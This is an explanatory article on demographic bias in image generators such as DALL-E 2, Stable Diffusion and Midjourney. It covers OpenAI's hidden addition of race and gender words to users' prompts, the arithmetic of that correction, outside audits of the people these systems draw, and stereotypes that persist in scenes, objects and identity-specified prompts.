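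The method stayed in use for more than a year. Offert and Phan repeated the test in October 2023 for *A sign that spells* (2024), a longer version of their article, using the prompt "A lawyer holding a sign that spells". The sign in the picture showed a garbled version of "East Asia".

### How the added words probably worked

OpenAI has not published the software, but its statements and the signs imply a sequence like this:

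1. Software checks whether the prompt describes a person.
2. It checks whether the prompt already gives that person's gender or race.
3. If not, it picks a gender, a race or both at random from a weighted list.
4. It adds the chosen words to the end of the prompt.
5. The image model, which has not changed, makes a picture from the longer prompt.

"A photo of a firefighter" might become "a photo of a firefighter Asian female". The phrasing is awkward, but a text encoder can usually handle loosely connected words.

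The first check seems to have been broad, since it let through Richard Zhang's stick figure, which needs no race. Baio's prompt, as Offert and Phan give it, doesn't mention a person, so either the check covered more than OpenAI described or they shortened what he typed. OpenAI said the correction applied when a user gave DALL-E a prompt, which would seem to exclude the "variations" feature, where the user supplies a picture and gets similar ones back.

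The second check is difficult because people can indicate identity in many ways. In July 2022, users on OpenAI's forum argued over this in a thread titled *DALLE - OpenAI is changing users prompts to be more diverse*. One of them linked to pictures made from the prompt "Mario as a real Italian man", which apparently showed a different ethnicity from the one stated. Another user called it a bad example, and it is only one prompt. Still, software that looks for words such as "white" or "Asian" could easily miss "Italian".

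OpenAI never publicly explained how it chose the weights in the third step. Matching the world's population by gender would mean a split very close to half and half. For race, the split depends on the list of categories, and the words on the signs came from different kinds of list. "Black" is a color, "Africa" is a continent and "East Asia" is a region. About 60% of the world's people live in Asia, so if the software followed the population closely, most pictures with an added race term should have shown people who looked Asian. A user in the United States might not have recognized that as an accurate mix.

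Putting the words at the end is simple because the software doesn't have to parse the sentence, but it can make the prompt ambiguous. The word "black" at the end of "a doctor talking to a patient" could describe the doctor, the patient or both, and in other prompts it might describe the color of an object.

### How far an added word can move the mix

Let $d$ be the share of women the model draws by default, $r$ the share of prompts that receive a gender term, and $t$ the share of those terms that are "woman" or "female". If the model always follows the term, the share of women in the pictures is

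$$\text{women} = (1 - r)\,d + r\,t$$

Suppose 5% of the images generated for "a CEO" show women by default, and the system adds a gender term to half of the prompts, split evenly between male and female terms. The unaltered prompts contribute 0.5 × 5% = 2.5 percentage points and the altered ones 0.5 × 50% = 25, so 27.5% of all the images show women. The table extends this invented example to other rates and to a "nurse" prompt with a default of 95% women.

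| Prompts that receive a gender term | Women among CEOs | Women among nurses | Disparity score for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 95% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 27.5% | 72.5% | 0.45 |
| 90% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

An even split of terms moves the images for both jobs toward an even mix of people, so the developer doesn't need to know which way each job is skewed. The mix becomes fully even only if every prompt gets a term. OpenAI did not publish how often it added terms. Baio concluded that only some prompts received them, which suggests the rate was below 100%, although some of the prompts without terms may have failed the first two checks.

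Users saw pictures in sets of four, which can make a partial correction look more complete than it is. If women made up 5% of the people shown by default, about 19% of sets would include at least one woman. If half of the pictures received a gender term, with a separate draw for each picture, about 72% of sets would include a woman, though women would still be only 27.5% of the people shown. If the software instead made one draw for the whole set, women's overall share would be the same, but only about 34% of sets would include a woman. OpenAI didn't say which method it used. An evaluation based on whether a set "included" diverse people would score the two methods very differently.

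### When the image model ignores the word

The calculation assumes that the image model always draws the gender named in the prompt. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) tested prompts that named both an occupation and a gender, and 5% of DALL-E 2's pictures showed the other gender. If the errors were equally common for men and women, they would cancel out in an even split of prompts. If they all came from prompts for women, so that one "female CEO" in ten was shown as a man, the 27.5% in the example would fall to 25%.

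Race terms also failed in some prompts. "Black mail carrier" and "black crane operator" produced pictures of people who looked white, and "East Asian garbage collector" produced mostly people who looked Southeast Asian. Each prompt pairs a group with a job, and the model's associations with the job may sometimes have been too strong for the added word to override. DALL-E 2 was still better suited to this correction than Stable Diffusion, which ignored such terms more often.

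In *ITI-GEN*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) also point out that some traits, such as skin tone, are hard to describe in words but easy to show in example photographs. (This Cheng Zhang is not the researcher who tested the signs.) ITI-GEN still adds to the end of the prompt and leaves the image model unchanged, but it adds a short string of learned embeddings instead of words.

To learn the added embeddings, the method first averages the CLIP embeddings of a few dozen reference photos of each category. It then adjusts the added embeddings until the difference between two prompts points in the same direction as the difference between the two sets of photos. A second term in the training loss keeps the new prompts close in meaning to the original. Learning one attribute took about five minutes on a single graphics processor. The developer then sets the mix of people by choosing how often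 to use each prompt, which is also how OpenAI's weights worked. But Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion, and nothing suggests that OpenAI used it for DALL-E 2.

### Changing the prompt and leaving the model alone

Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the July correction "a sticking plaster" in New Scientist. She argued that models show racist and sexist tendencies because the society that produced their training data has them, and that a quick technical fix makes a model seem less biased without changing that society. This is true, but it would be equally true of a perfectly retrained model, so no image generator could meet this standard.

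Offert and Phan object that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". In their view, the company had begun to treat its model as a finished picture of the visual world, so any fault had to lie in what people typed. They also reject the word "bias" because it suggests a statistical error, whereas they think the model accurately reproduced the whiteness that dominates Western visual culture. They call the correction self-serving because it coincided with DALL-E 2's commercial launch.

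The available evidence supports the point about the model. OpenAI's description of the July technique mentions no change to the weights, and the default remained for any prompt the software missed. The point about motive is weaker, because a company about to admit a million users has both commercial and safety reasons to correct its product, and the timing fits both. Offert and Phan accept that someone comparing pictures from before and after July 18 would have seen a real improvement.

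Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, told The Daily Beast that the correction was technically "a band-aid" that left the bias inside the system. But she also called it "better than nothing", because people see only the output, and the output is what affects them.

Adding words to users' prompts was practical because it was quick and needed no retraining. One user on the forum wanted OpenAI to build a better dataset instead. Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical to collect large-scale training data balanced across every attribute of interest, and training on it takes a great deal of computing power. Phan, in *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, calls these prompt fixes extremely brittle but concedes that they are often the only ones available.

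Adding words to prompts is also easy to undo, because a developer can quickly delete a term that causes trouble. Prompts without people in them don't change. The method makes the intended mix explicit, because someone has to write down a weight for each group. A developer who alters the training data can only estimate what mix will come out.

Adding words to prompts works only if the model can already draw the people it leaves out by default. One user in the forum thread had noticed that "beautiful women" produced women who looked white, but that DALL-E 2 could easily draw a Black woman or man when asked. The user suggested describing the change more kindly, as "no default ethnicity".

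### What hiding the words cost

Others in the thread objected that OpenAI was editing their words without consent. Some had written their prompts carefully and did not want extra terms interfering with the result. The complaint is strongest where the software overrode something the user had specified. When a user typed only "a firefighter", the system had to choose the person's gender and race even without the added words, and the user had not consented to the old default either.

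Concealment also hindered research. *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"* (Salvaggio, 2023) named the practice and argued that it stops users from discovering either a model's real biases or the measures taken against them. By the formula above, a count of 27.5% women in DALL-E 2's pictures of chief executives could result from a default of 5% with terms added to half of the prompts, or a default of 20% with terms added to a quarter of them. To tell which, an outsider would need pictures made without the added words, and OpenAI gave users no way to turn them off.

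Salvaggio also doubted that the added words achieved much even when they worked. He argued that replacing a stereotyped white man in a lab coat with a stereotyped Black woman in a lab coat changes who appears in the picture but not the picture's logic.

The method did not require this secrecy. OpenAI could have shown users the final prompt next to the picture, as it later did in ChatGPT, where a language model rewrote prompts for DALL-E 3.

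## Counting faces: outside audits of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI published no counts of the people in DALL-E 2's pictures, before or after the July correction. In 2023 other researchers published their own counts, and several compared DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion. Anyone can run Stable Diffusion unaltered, so researchers could measure the model itself. With DALL-E 2, they could measure only the service OpenAI was running at the time, which may have added words to their prompts.

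### Measuring variety without labeling faces

The largest of these audits, *Stable Bias* by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, compared DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2. Each prompt was "Photo portrait of a" followed by one of 146 job titles, most of them from US labor statistics. The researchers generated 210 pictures per job with each system, about 92,000 in all.

The researchers compared the job pictures with a reference set instead of labeling gender or race. They built the set by combining 17 phrases for ethnicity with four for gender, such as "woman" and "non-binary person", and generating 2,040 pictures from the 68 prompts. A model trained to answer questions about images converted each picture into an embedding, and an algorithm grouped similar embeddings into clusters. One cluster, for example, contained mostly pictures from prompts for Black women, and another mostly pictures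 from prompts for white men. The researchers then matched each job picture to a cluster.

To measure variety, they calculated the entropy of the pictures' distribution over the clusters:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of pictures in cluster $k$. If every picture falls into one cluster, the entropy is 0. An even spread over 12 clusters gives the maximum, $\log_2 12$, or about 3.58. The score is easier to read as $2^H$, the number of equally full clusters that would have the same entropy.

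| System | Entropy, reference prompts | Entropy, job prompts | Equally full clusters, job prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.40 | 2.30 | 4.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 3.43 | 1.86 | 3.6 |
| DALL-E 2 | 3.35 | 1.36 | 2.6 |

All three systems could draw a wide range of people when the prompt asked for them. When the prompt named only a job, DALL-E 2's pictures were the least varied. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers used 48 clusters or CLIP embeddings.

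The score pools all the jobs, so a system can raise it by stereotyping some jobs as male and others as female. If it drew only men for half of the jobs and only women for the other half, its pictures would fall into at least two clusters, even though no single job showed both men and women. This explains some of Stable Diffusion 1.4's lead. About 95% of its receptionists fell into a cluster of mostly women, and 98% of its truck drivers fell into a cluster of mostly men.

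The clusters show which groups rarely appear, another thing entropy doesn't measure. The cluster built mainly from prompts for white men, or for people of unspecified gender and race, received 74% of DALL-E 2's job pictures and 47% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's. The cluster most associated with Black women received 0.1% and 3.9%, respectively.

Luccioni and colleagues then sorted the jobs into fifths by the share of women in the US workforce. The table compares that share with the percentage of pictures in clusters where "woman" was a leading word in the reference prompts. That percentage is only a rough measure of how many pictures show women, because those clusters also contain some pictures from other prompts.

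| Jobs | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fifth with the most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the real share of women in the jobs with the lowest and highest shares of women but showed too few women in the jobs between, while DALL-E 2 showed too few across the whole range. The racial pattern was similar. In the jobs with the highest share of Black workers, Black people make up 22.1% of the workforce, but clusters associated with Black people received 16.8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images and 4.5% of DALL-E 2's.

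As a separate check, the researchers had an automatic captioning model describe the pictures and counted words such as "man" and "woman". Women appeared in 20% of the gendered captions for DALL-E 2 and 38% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some of DALL-E 2's results went against stereotype. Only 12.5% of the gendered captions for its hairdressers mentioned women, who hold 92% of those jobs in the United States. The figure for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 94%. DALL-E 2 seems to have had a general bias toward showing men, in addition to its associations with particular jobs.

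The audit also covered popular versions of Stable Diffusion that other developers had fine-tuned, and their results varied widely. For the middle fifth of jobs, 61% of the pictures from one version, DreamShaper, fell in the clusters associated with women, more than women's share of the workforce. But for the jobs with the most Black workers, only 3.7% of its pictures fell in the clusters associated with Black people. The same round of training can increase the share of women in a model's pictures and reduce the share of Black people, so someone who audited only gender could mistake the result for progress.

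### Almost no women among the chief executives

Other researchers did label the faces. For *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Ranjita Naik and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft collected 50 pictures of people per neutral prompt from DALL-E 2 and from Stable Diffusion 1. Three crowd workers labeled the perceived gender, race and age of the person in each picture, and the researchers kept a label if at least two workers agreed.

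DALL-E 2 drew almost no women as chief executives or computer programmers, and Stable Diffusion drew almost only women as nurses and housekeepers. The images were compared with US labor statistics for 43 jobs. The share of women shown was within five percentage points of the actual share for eight of those jobs with DALL-E 2 and seven with Stable Diffusion.

Across jobs, however, the share of women in DALL-E 2's images had a correlation of 0.84 with their share of the workforce (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). These results are compatible because correlation measures whether jobs with more women in reality also have more women in the pictures, not how far apart the two shares are. A model can therefore score well even if a group that makes up 30% of a job's workforce is almost absent from the pictures.

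Race followed the workforce much less closely. The correlation for the share of Black workers was 0.30 for DALL-E 2 and 0.51 for Stable Diffusion. In 72% of the jobs, none of DALL-E 2's pictures showed a person the raters saw as Black, compared with 37% for Stable Diffusion. But DALL-E 2 also underrepresented white people by more than 50% among nurses, housekeepers and childcare workers.

Given only the word "person", DALL-E 2 produced 70% men and Stable Diffusion produced 66% women. At least 70% of the people in both models' images looked white, and DALL-E 2's images included nobody who looked East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern. DALL-E 2 produced only men for the adjectives "intelligent" and "rational", while "warm" and "sensitive" were among the few traits for which it produced at least as many women as men.

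Naik and Nushi worded their prompts differently for each model, so some of the difference between the models' results could come from the prompts. They asked DALL-E 2 for "a portrait of" a person and Stable Diffusion for "a photo of" one, because they had found that these phrases produced the clearest faces. The attorney example from Seshadri and colleagues showed that a change this small can reverse the majority gender for a job.

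Another well-known audit, *DALL-Eval* by Cho, Zala and Bansal, compared Stable Diffusion with minDALL-E, a smaller open model. It used job prompts that named no gender and checked the results both automatically and by eye. Stable Diffusion was more likely than minDALL-E to favor one gender or skin tone. According to Naik and Nushi, the audit did not test DALL-E 2, although people sometimes take it as evidence about that model because of its name. It therefore can't show how well OpenAI's correction worked.

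### Was the July correction active?

Both audits that tested DALL-E 2 across many jobs used OpenAI's programming interface, or API, which lets software send prompts directly. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) announced on November 3 that all developers could use it. That was more than three months after OpenAI began adding words to prompts.

The date alone doesn't show whether the API also used the technique announced in July. When OpenAI announced the API in November, it promised developers "built-in mitigations" and gave filters for hate symbols and gore as examples, but didn't mention the July technique. In July, it had said the technique worked at the system level, but not whether that would include a future API.

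Luccioni and colleagues began their project in early 2023, so their pictures came after the correction. They acknowledged that they could not rule out hidden changes to their prompts or confirm that they had reached the same model on different days. Naik and Nushi published in August 2023 but did not say when they generated their pictures. Microsoft was one of a few customers already building products with DALL-E before the API opened to everyone, so Naik and Nushi may have had access earlier than other researchers.

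The counts provide indirect evidence about OpenAI's correction. OpenAI had said that the prompts "firefighter" and "CEO" would trigger it. Luccioni and colleagues generated 210 pictures for each, and none of the gendered captions for either job mentioned a woman.

If the API had added a gender term to just one prompt in ten, and half of those terms were female, about ten of the 210 executives should have been women. The chance of getting none would be roughly 1 in 50,000. If the software instead chose one term for each batch of ten pictures, it would have made only 21 choices, and a set without women would be unsurprising at the same one-in-ten rate. But if half of the batches had received a term, the chance of getting no women would be only about 1 in 400.

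The captioning model may have mistaken some women for men, especially in firefighting gear. But the clusters support its result for executives, since 98% of the executives fell into the cluster dominated by white men. DALL-E 2 is also unlikely to have ignored the added words, because it drew the stated gender about 95% of the time when Naik and Nushi specified one. So the correction was probably inactive for these API prompts, or applied too rarely to make much difference. Luccioni and colleagues' low scores for DALL-E 2 may reflect the uncorrected model rather than what visitors to OpenAI's website saw.

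Studies of generated pictures of doctors found more variety in DALL-E 2's images. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Overcoming AI's diversity problem when creating images* describes a study in *JAMA Surgery* that tested DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, another commercial image generator. In May 2023 the researchers generated 2,400 pictures with the prompt "a photo of the face of a" followed by one of eight surgical specialties. Seven reviewers sorted the pictures by perceived gender and race.

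Women made up 15.9% of the surgeons in DALL-E 2's images, 1.8% in Stable Diffusion's and none in Midjourney's. The share who did not look white was 22.6% for DALL-E 2 and below 1% for the other two. DALL-E 2's shares were close to those among practicing US surgeons, of whom 14.7% are women and 22.8% are not white. But its images underrepresented both groups compared with surgeons in training, of whom 35.8% are women and 37.4% are not white.

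Two other studies found similar results. *Perception of Race and Sex Diversity in Ophthalmology by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) used 1,560 DALL-E 2 pictures of American eye doctors, and 22.5% of the doctors looked female. Cevik (2023), in *Assessment of the bias of artificial intelligence generated images*, counted nine women (28%) among 32 surgeons drawn by DALL-E 2 and classified half of the surgeons as having dark skin. Midjourney's 32 surgeons included four women and nobody with dark skin. With only 32 surgeons per generator, Cevik's percentages are rough.

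| Audit | Date of the DALL-E 2 pictures | Access | Women in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luccioni and colleagues | 2023 | API | 0% of CEOs, 2% of doctors |
| Naik and Nushi | By August 2023 | API | Almost no CEOs |
| *JAMA Surgery* study | May 2023 | Uncertain | 15.9% of surgeons |
| *Perception of Race and Sex Diversity in Ophthalmology by Artificial Intelligence* | By August 2023 | Uncertain | 22.5% of eye doctors |
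| Cevik | By the end of 2023 | Uncertain | 28% of surgeons |

All the pictures with a known date were made after July 2022, so none of these audits compares results from before and after the correction. If the medical researchers used the website and the correction ran only there, that could explain why the audits' results differ. With a default of 2% women, adding a gender term to about 29% of prompts would produce the 15.9% in the *JAMA Surgery* study. This explanation is a guess, because it is uncertain whether the medical researchers used the website, and the studies also differed in their jobs, prompts and labeling methods.

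### Does Stable Diffusion exaggerate its training data?

The differences between Stable Diffusion's images and the US workforce don't show whether the model amplified the bias in its training images, and researchers disagree about whether it did. Friedrich and colleagues found that it did, using comparison images chosen by how well they matched the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues later chose comparison images by caption and traced most of the apparent amplification to differences between captions and prompts.

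A simple search for captions containing a job title returns text unlike a typical test prompt. Almost 60% of the captions found this way contained explicit gender information, and many described clothing, activities or places. Some referred to a different job altogether. Captions with the word "president" mentioned the head of a basketball club's operations and the head of a local business association, whereas Stable Diffusion tended to draw a national leader, often an American one. Comparing the captioned images with the generated ones therefore partly means comparing different occupations.

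The table shows the amplification that remained in Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percentage points. It separates the effect of removing captions with gender words from the effect of keeping only the 500 captions per job that most resembled the prompt.

| Training captions in the comparison | "A photo of the face of a ..." | "A portrait photo of a ..." | Average of four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that name the job | 10.24 | 17.57 | 12.57 |
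| No gender words | 6.49 | 13.58 | 8.66 |
| Most similar to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 1.11 | 8.72 | 4.35 |

For the first prompt, the remainder is small enough to be chance. For the second, half of the original gap survives.

Seshadri and colleagues got an average of 0.68 points when they used the training captions as prompts. That figure makes the model look better than it is, because many of those captions state the person's gender, and the model's images matched the stated gender 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, the average was 2.05 points, which is still small but is a better estimate of how much the model adds when the prompt doesn't specify a gender.

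The method leaves out jobs that switched from mostly women to mostly men, or the reverse, between the training images and the generated ones. These could include some of the largest changes. It also can't isolate the effect of CLIP's text encoder, because OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data.

How to correct the skew depends on its cause. If the model mostly reproduces what it learned from captions without gender words, changing how it learns may accomplish little. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people actually use. More images of female engineers would then have plain captions such as "an engineer", and the model would learn to draw women more often for that phrase. The share of women could rise from about 10% toward the 25% in the training images, but rewriting captions alone would not raise it much further.

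### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Newer versions of Stable Diffusion did not become steadily fairer. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested versions 1.5, 2.1, SDXL and 3 Medium on 20 jobs, 10 historically male and 10 historically female. They wrote five neutral prompts for each job and generated 20 pictures per prompt with each model, 8,000 in all. DeepFace, an open-source program for analyzing faces, labeled the person in each picture as a man or a woman.

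| Model | Pictures labeled as men | Average distance from an even split | Average gap from the US workforce's share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | −27.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | −27.6 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | −31.2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | −20.4 points |

SDXL did worst on all three measures, even though it is widely used and newer than the first two models. Whether Stable Diffusion 3 Medium improved on version 1.5 depends on the gender mix used for comparison. It came closer to the US workforce, mainly because it drew more women in jobs that women dominate. But on average its jobs were no closer to an even split, and 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88% in the earlier models.

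Some of the largest gaps were in jobs that are nearly gender-balanced in reality. Women make up 48% of US scientists but only 1–18% of the scientists these models drew. About 82% of US social workers are women, compared with 20–29% of those drawn by the first three models and 55% of those drawn by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The share of people labeled white rose slightly over the four generations, from 56.7% to 62.0%.

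Gupta and Brown also report that newer models respond more to changes in wording. For each job, they measured how much the share of men varied across the five prompts. The average standard deviation rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Some of this increase may be noise, because each prompt had only 20 pictures and random variation is greatest when a job is split evenly between men and women. With an even split, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 11 points, and version 3 Medium brought some jobs, such as teacher and social worker, close to one.

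The results for historically female jobs are harder to accept. DeepFace labeled 57.6% of these pictures as men, including 35% of the nurses from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Naik and Nushi had found almost no male nurses in version 1. DeepFace also labeled most hair stylists as men in all four models, although Luccioni and colleagues had found that 94% of version 1.4's hairdressers were women. The early versions are closely related, so changes to the model seem unlikely to explain such large differences.

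The prompts may account for some of the disagreement, since two of the five asked for a workplace scene in which faces could be small. The classifier may also have contributed, because Gupta and Brown ran DeepFace with a setting that lets it return a label even when it can't find a face. One of them checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with 48 of the labels, but 50 pictures is fewer than one for each combination of job and model, so the check could have missed errors concentrated among nurses or hair stylists. The findings for engineers, programmers and firefighters are more secure because they match those of the earlier audits.

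The ranking of the four models is also more reliable than the exact percentages, because the same classifier labeled every picture. But all four generated pictures at 512 by 512 pixels, while SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium were designed for 1,024 by 1,024. The lower resolution may have affected the newer models' pictures or DeepFace's labels.

Gupta and Brown also ran an exploratory test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1, with 20 pictures for each of five jobs. The model drew 80% of programmers as men, compared with 97–100% for the Stable Diffusion models, and 70% of firefighters, compared with 94–100%. All of its construction workers were men. Gupta and Brown report an overall share of men of 68.5%, compared with 84.5% for Stable Diffusion, but a share of 100 pictures must be a whole percentage, and the figures for the five jobs average 70%.

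The choice of jobs also favored GPT-image-1. The researchers picked the five they judged most stereotyped in the Stable Diffusion results, so almost any other model would be likely to look better on them. Because they reached GPT-image-1 through OpenAI's API, they also could not separate the model's own behavior from any changes OpenAI's software might have made to the prompt. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tests GPT-image-1's successor, GPT Image 1.5, more fully but has the same limitation.

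## Stereotypes that remain when the prompt names the person's identity

OpenAI added words such as "Asian" or "female" to DALL-E 2 users' prompts, which could change how many people of each group appeared. But these words don't specify what a person is doing, what they own or where they live, so the image generator still fills in those details from its training.

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined the whole image. They worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and chose striking examples, partly because they expected these to alert people more effectively than statistics. Most of their examples therefore show that a stereotype occurs, but not how often.

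### Traits, jobs and empty kitchens

Bianchi and colleagues first generated 100 pictures for each of ten descriptions that named no race, gender or nationality. "An attractive person" produced faces with features such as pale skin, blue eyes and long, straight hair. "A poor person" and "a thug" produced faces with dark skin, and "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards. The researchers consider some of these prompts harmful in themselves, because poverty isn't visible in a face, so any picture of "the face of a poor person" has to rely on a guess.

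The researchers then tested ten jobs, sorting the generated faces by comparing their CLIP embeddings with those of photographed people who had stated their own race and gender. In the United States, cooks are more likely than chefs to be white, but chefs earn nearly twice as much. Stable Diffusion drew most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white. If it had only exaggerated the workforce's skew, it would have drawn a larger share of cooks than of chefs as white, so the researchers concluded that it associated whiteness with prestige. However, CLIP has its own associations with jobs, which may have affected the sorting.

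Pictures without people followed a similar pattern. The researchers compared pictures of various household objects from prompts that named no region with pictures from prompts that added "in North America", "in Asia" or "in Africa". The pictures from prompts without a region were closest to the North American ones for 100% of backyards, 99% of front doors and 96% of kitchens. The African versions showed signs of poverty. Software that adds a race or gender to descriptions of people would not change these pictures, because their prompts don't describe people.

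### When the prompt contradicts the stereotype

Naming an identity can also introduce a stereotype that the prompt would not otherwise have produced. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for images of an American, an Ethiopian and an Iraqi man with his car, the American's car was shiny and new, while the other two were in bad condition. The prompt "an Ethiopian man" often produced a man who looked malnourished, and "an Iraqi man" could produce a man in a scene of war. Adding identity words to prompts may therefore introduce stereotypes too. One of the signs that Offert and Phan described read "Africa", and a word like that might change the car or the house as well as the person.

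The researchers next tried to override the stereotypes by contradicting them in the prompt.

| Prompt | What Stable Diffusion drew |
|---|---|
| "a white poor person" | Mostly people with darker skin, some with features such as blue eyes |
| "a white terrorist" | Many people with long beards |
| "an African man and his fancy house" | A man with a simple hut or broken structure |
| "an African man and his mansion" | Much the same |
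| "a wealthy African man and his house" | The same kind of house, but the man wore a suit |

Adding "from diverse cultures" to the prompt produced more varied pictures of software developers and flight attendants, but 100 pictures each of "exotic" people and terrorists kept their usual features. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the model treated "diverse" as meaning different from white Americans. If so, the phrase could not add variety to groups that the model already drew as foreign.

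The researchers found a photograph of a rich African man in front of an ornate house with Google Image Search, so the failures weren't due to a complete absence of such pictures. Stable Diffusion's training data may have contained too few of them, or the association between Africa and poverty may have been too strong for one word to override. The early model was also worse than DALL-E 2 at following identity words in general.

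Newer tools still have this problem. *What If AI Carried Her Imagination?* (2026) describes a weekend program in which Black girls made illustrated stories with AI. One girl asked for a character with "light skin", which in Black communities commonly means a lighter-skinned Black person, and got a white girl. She eventually got the character she wanted by asking for "an African girl". Another girl asked for "darker skin" more than six times without success, then tried "African American" and "Blacker". In both cases, naming a group worked better than describing the person's skin.

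### DALL-E with its guardrails on

Bianchi and colleagues also tested DALL-E after OpenAI had added its safeguards. Its pictures of people in various jobs showed a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features. The researchers credited OpenAI's "guardrails" but did not establish which measure was responsible. The variety suggests that the July correction was active in the version they used, unlike in some later audits that used the API.

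DALL-E also drew a simpler, more worn house beside "an African man" than beside "an American man". When the prompt asked for both men next to a house, the house was in good condition, so the model was able to draw an African man beside such a house.

For "a disabled woman leading a meeting", DALL-E drew a visibly disabled woman watching someone else lead it. When the researchers replaced "disabled" with "blonde", the woman led the meeting. The comparison is stronger evidence than a single odd picture because it shows that DALL-E could draw a woman in that role. But the researchers took their examples from the first page of results, so they can't show how often the failure occurred. Adding a race to the prompt would not have helped, because the wrong person would still have been leading the meeting.

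### Black doctors and white children

In 2023 Arsenii Alenichev, Koen Peeters Grietens and Patricia Kingori tried to reverse a familiar image from charity campaigns, the "white saviour" who rescues suffering Black people. According to the Ethox Centre, a bioethics center at the University of Oxford, they asked Midjourney 5.1 for Black African doctors or traditional healers giving medicine, vaccines or care to sick white children. The prompt "Black African doctor is helping poor and sick White children, photojournalism" produced a white doctor helping Black children. The team got hundreds of pictures that repeated the stereotypes it was trying to reverse, and published its findings in *The Lancet Global Health*.

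Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, but the Association of Health Care Journalists reported that it couldn't seem to put them in the same picture. Image generators often attach adjectives to the wrong noun, which may be part of the problem. They might also mix up the colors in a prompt for a doctor in a red coat and a child in a blue one. But if Midjourney had assigned "Black" and "white" at random, it should have produced the requested picture fairly often. Its persistent errors in one direction suggest that a stereotype determined which person got which adjective.

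Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues returned to the subject with the sociologist Jonathan Shaffer in *The elephant in the room* (2024). They gave Midjourney the prompt "doctors help children in Africa". One picture showed an elephant as the doctor, and another repeated the white saviour image. The researchers also timed a search for similar stereotypes in real images, and within a minute found a volunteering website that advertised help for Kenyan villages and encounters with elephants.

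They argue that repairing datasets and algorithms would bring only short-term comfort, because the real images come from a long history of exploitation. They would rather invest in local photojournalism and change the conditions that make charity pictures necessary. Their explanation of the stereotype's origin is plausible, but it doesn't show that technical corrections are useless. They report that organizations including Amnesty International and the World Health Organization have already used AI-generated images, and these organizations would benefit now from a generator that could draw the requested doctor.

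### Who counts as the default

Linguists call a word form "marked" when it has an added element, such as the "s" in English plurals. *Marked Personas* (2023), a study of stereotypes in language models, applies the idea to people. Speakers tend to treat a dominant group as the default and mention identity mainly when someone belongs to another group. American texts, for example, usually don't mention that a person is white. Web captions follow a similar pattern for gender, as the training images of mechanics showed.

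Ferreira (2025), in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, uses this idea to connect two problems, that an image generator can portray a group negatively and that it can treat the dominant group as normal and everyone else as an exception. In his account, the scene determines which happens. The generator puts the default person in an ordinary office or church, and someone from a minority in a scene that people associate with that minority. Changing each group's overall share of the images would not change this pattern.

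He also doubts that many prompts have a correct mix of people, since a technology conference in Silicon Valley would have different attendees from one in Nairobi. This is a good objection to a single target distribution, but it doesn't justify showing white men at nearly every conference.

Ferreira tested whether detailed scenes would reveal more than short prompts by having ChatGPT-4o write 80 short stories about pastors, rappers, judges and poets without naming anyone's race or gender. ChatGPT then turned the stories into prompts for DALL-E 3, which drew all 20 pastors and all 20 judges as white men. Across the whole set, the main figure was a woman in four pictures and someone who did not look white in eight, but women appeared in the background of 60 pictures and people who did not look white in the background of 25.

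Crowds account for some of this contrast, because a group of onlookers has more chances to include a woman than a single main figure does. But if each onlooker had the same 5% chance of being a woman as the main figure, a background would need about 27 people to include a woman three-quarters of the time. Some pictures had crowds that large, but probably not enough of them did to explain the whole difference.

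The evidence that the scene affects the race of the person pictured is weaker. The only poet who did not look white appeared at a "cultural festival". Ferreira thinks a soup kitchen or a civil rights march might have produced a Black pastor, but none of the stories about pastors used those scenes, and he did not try them himself. He also classified all the pictures himself. He suspects that the long prompts bypassed OpenAI's measures for increasing variety, but he did not run short prompts on the same system for comparison.

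### A man and a woman in the same job

*Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty et al., 2026) measured how image generators draw men and women when the prompt specifies the person's gender. The researchers tested four models with public weights: Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and PixArt-Σ. They chose 20 jobs, ranging from electrician (2.9% of US workers are women) to hairdresser (92.1%). For each job, they asked for a realistic photograph of a man and then of a woman, starting both pictures from the same noise so that any difference within a pair came from the one changed word.

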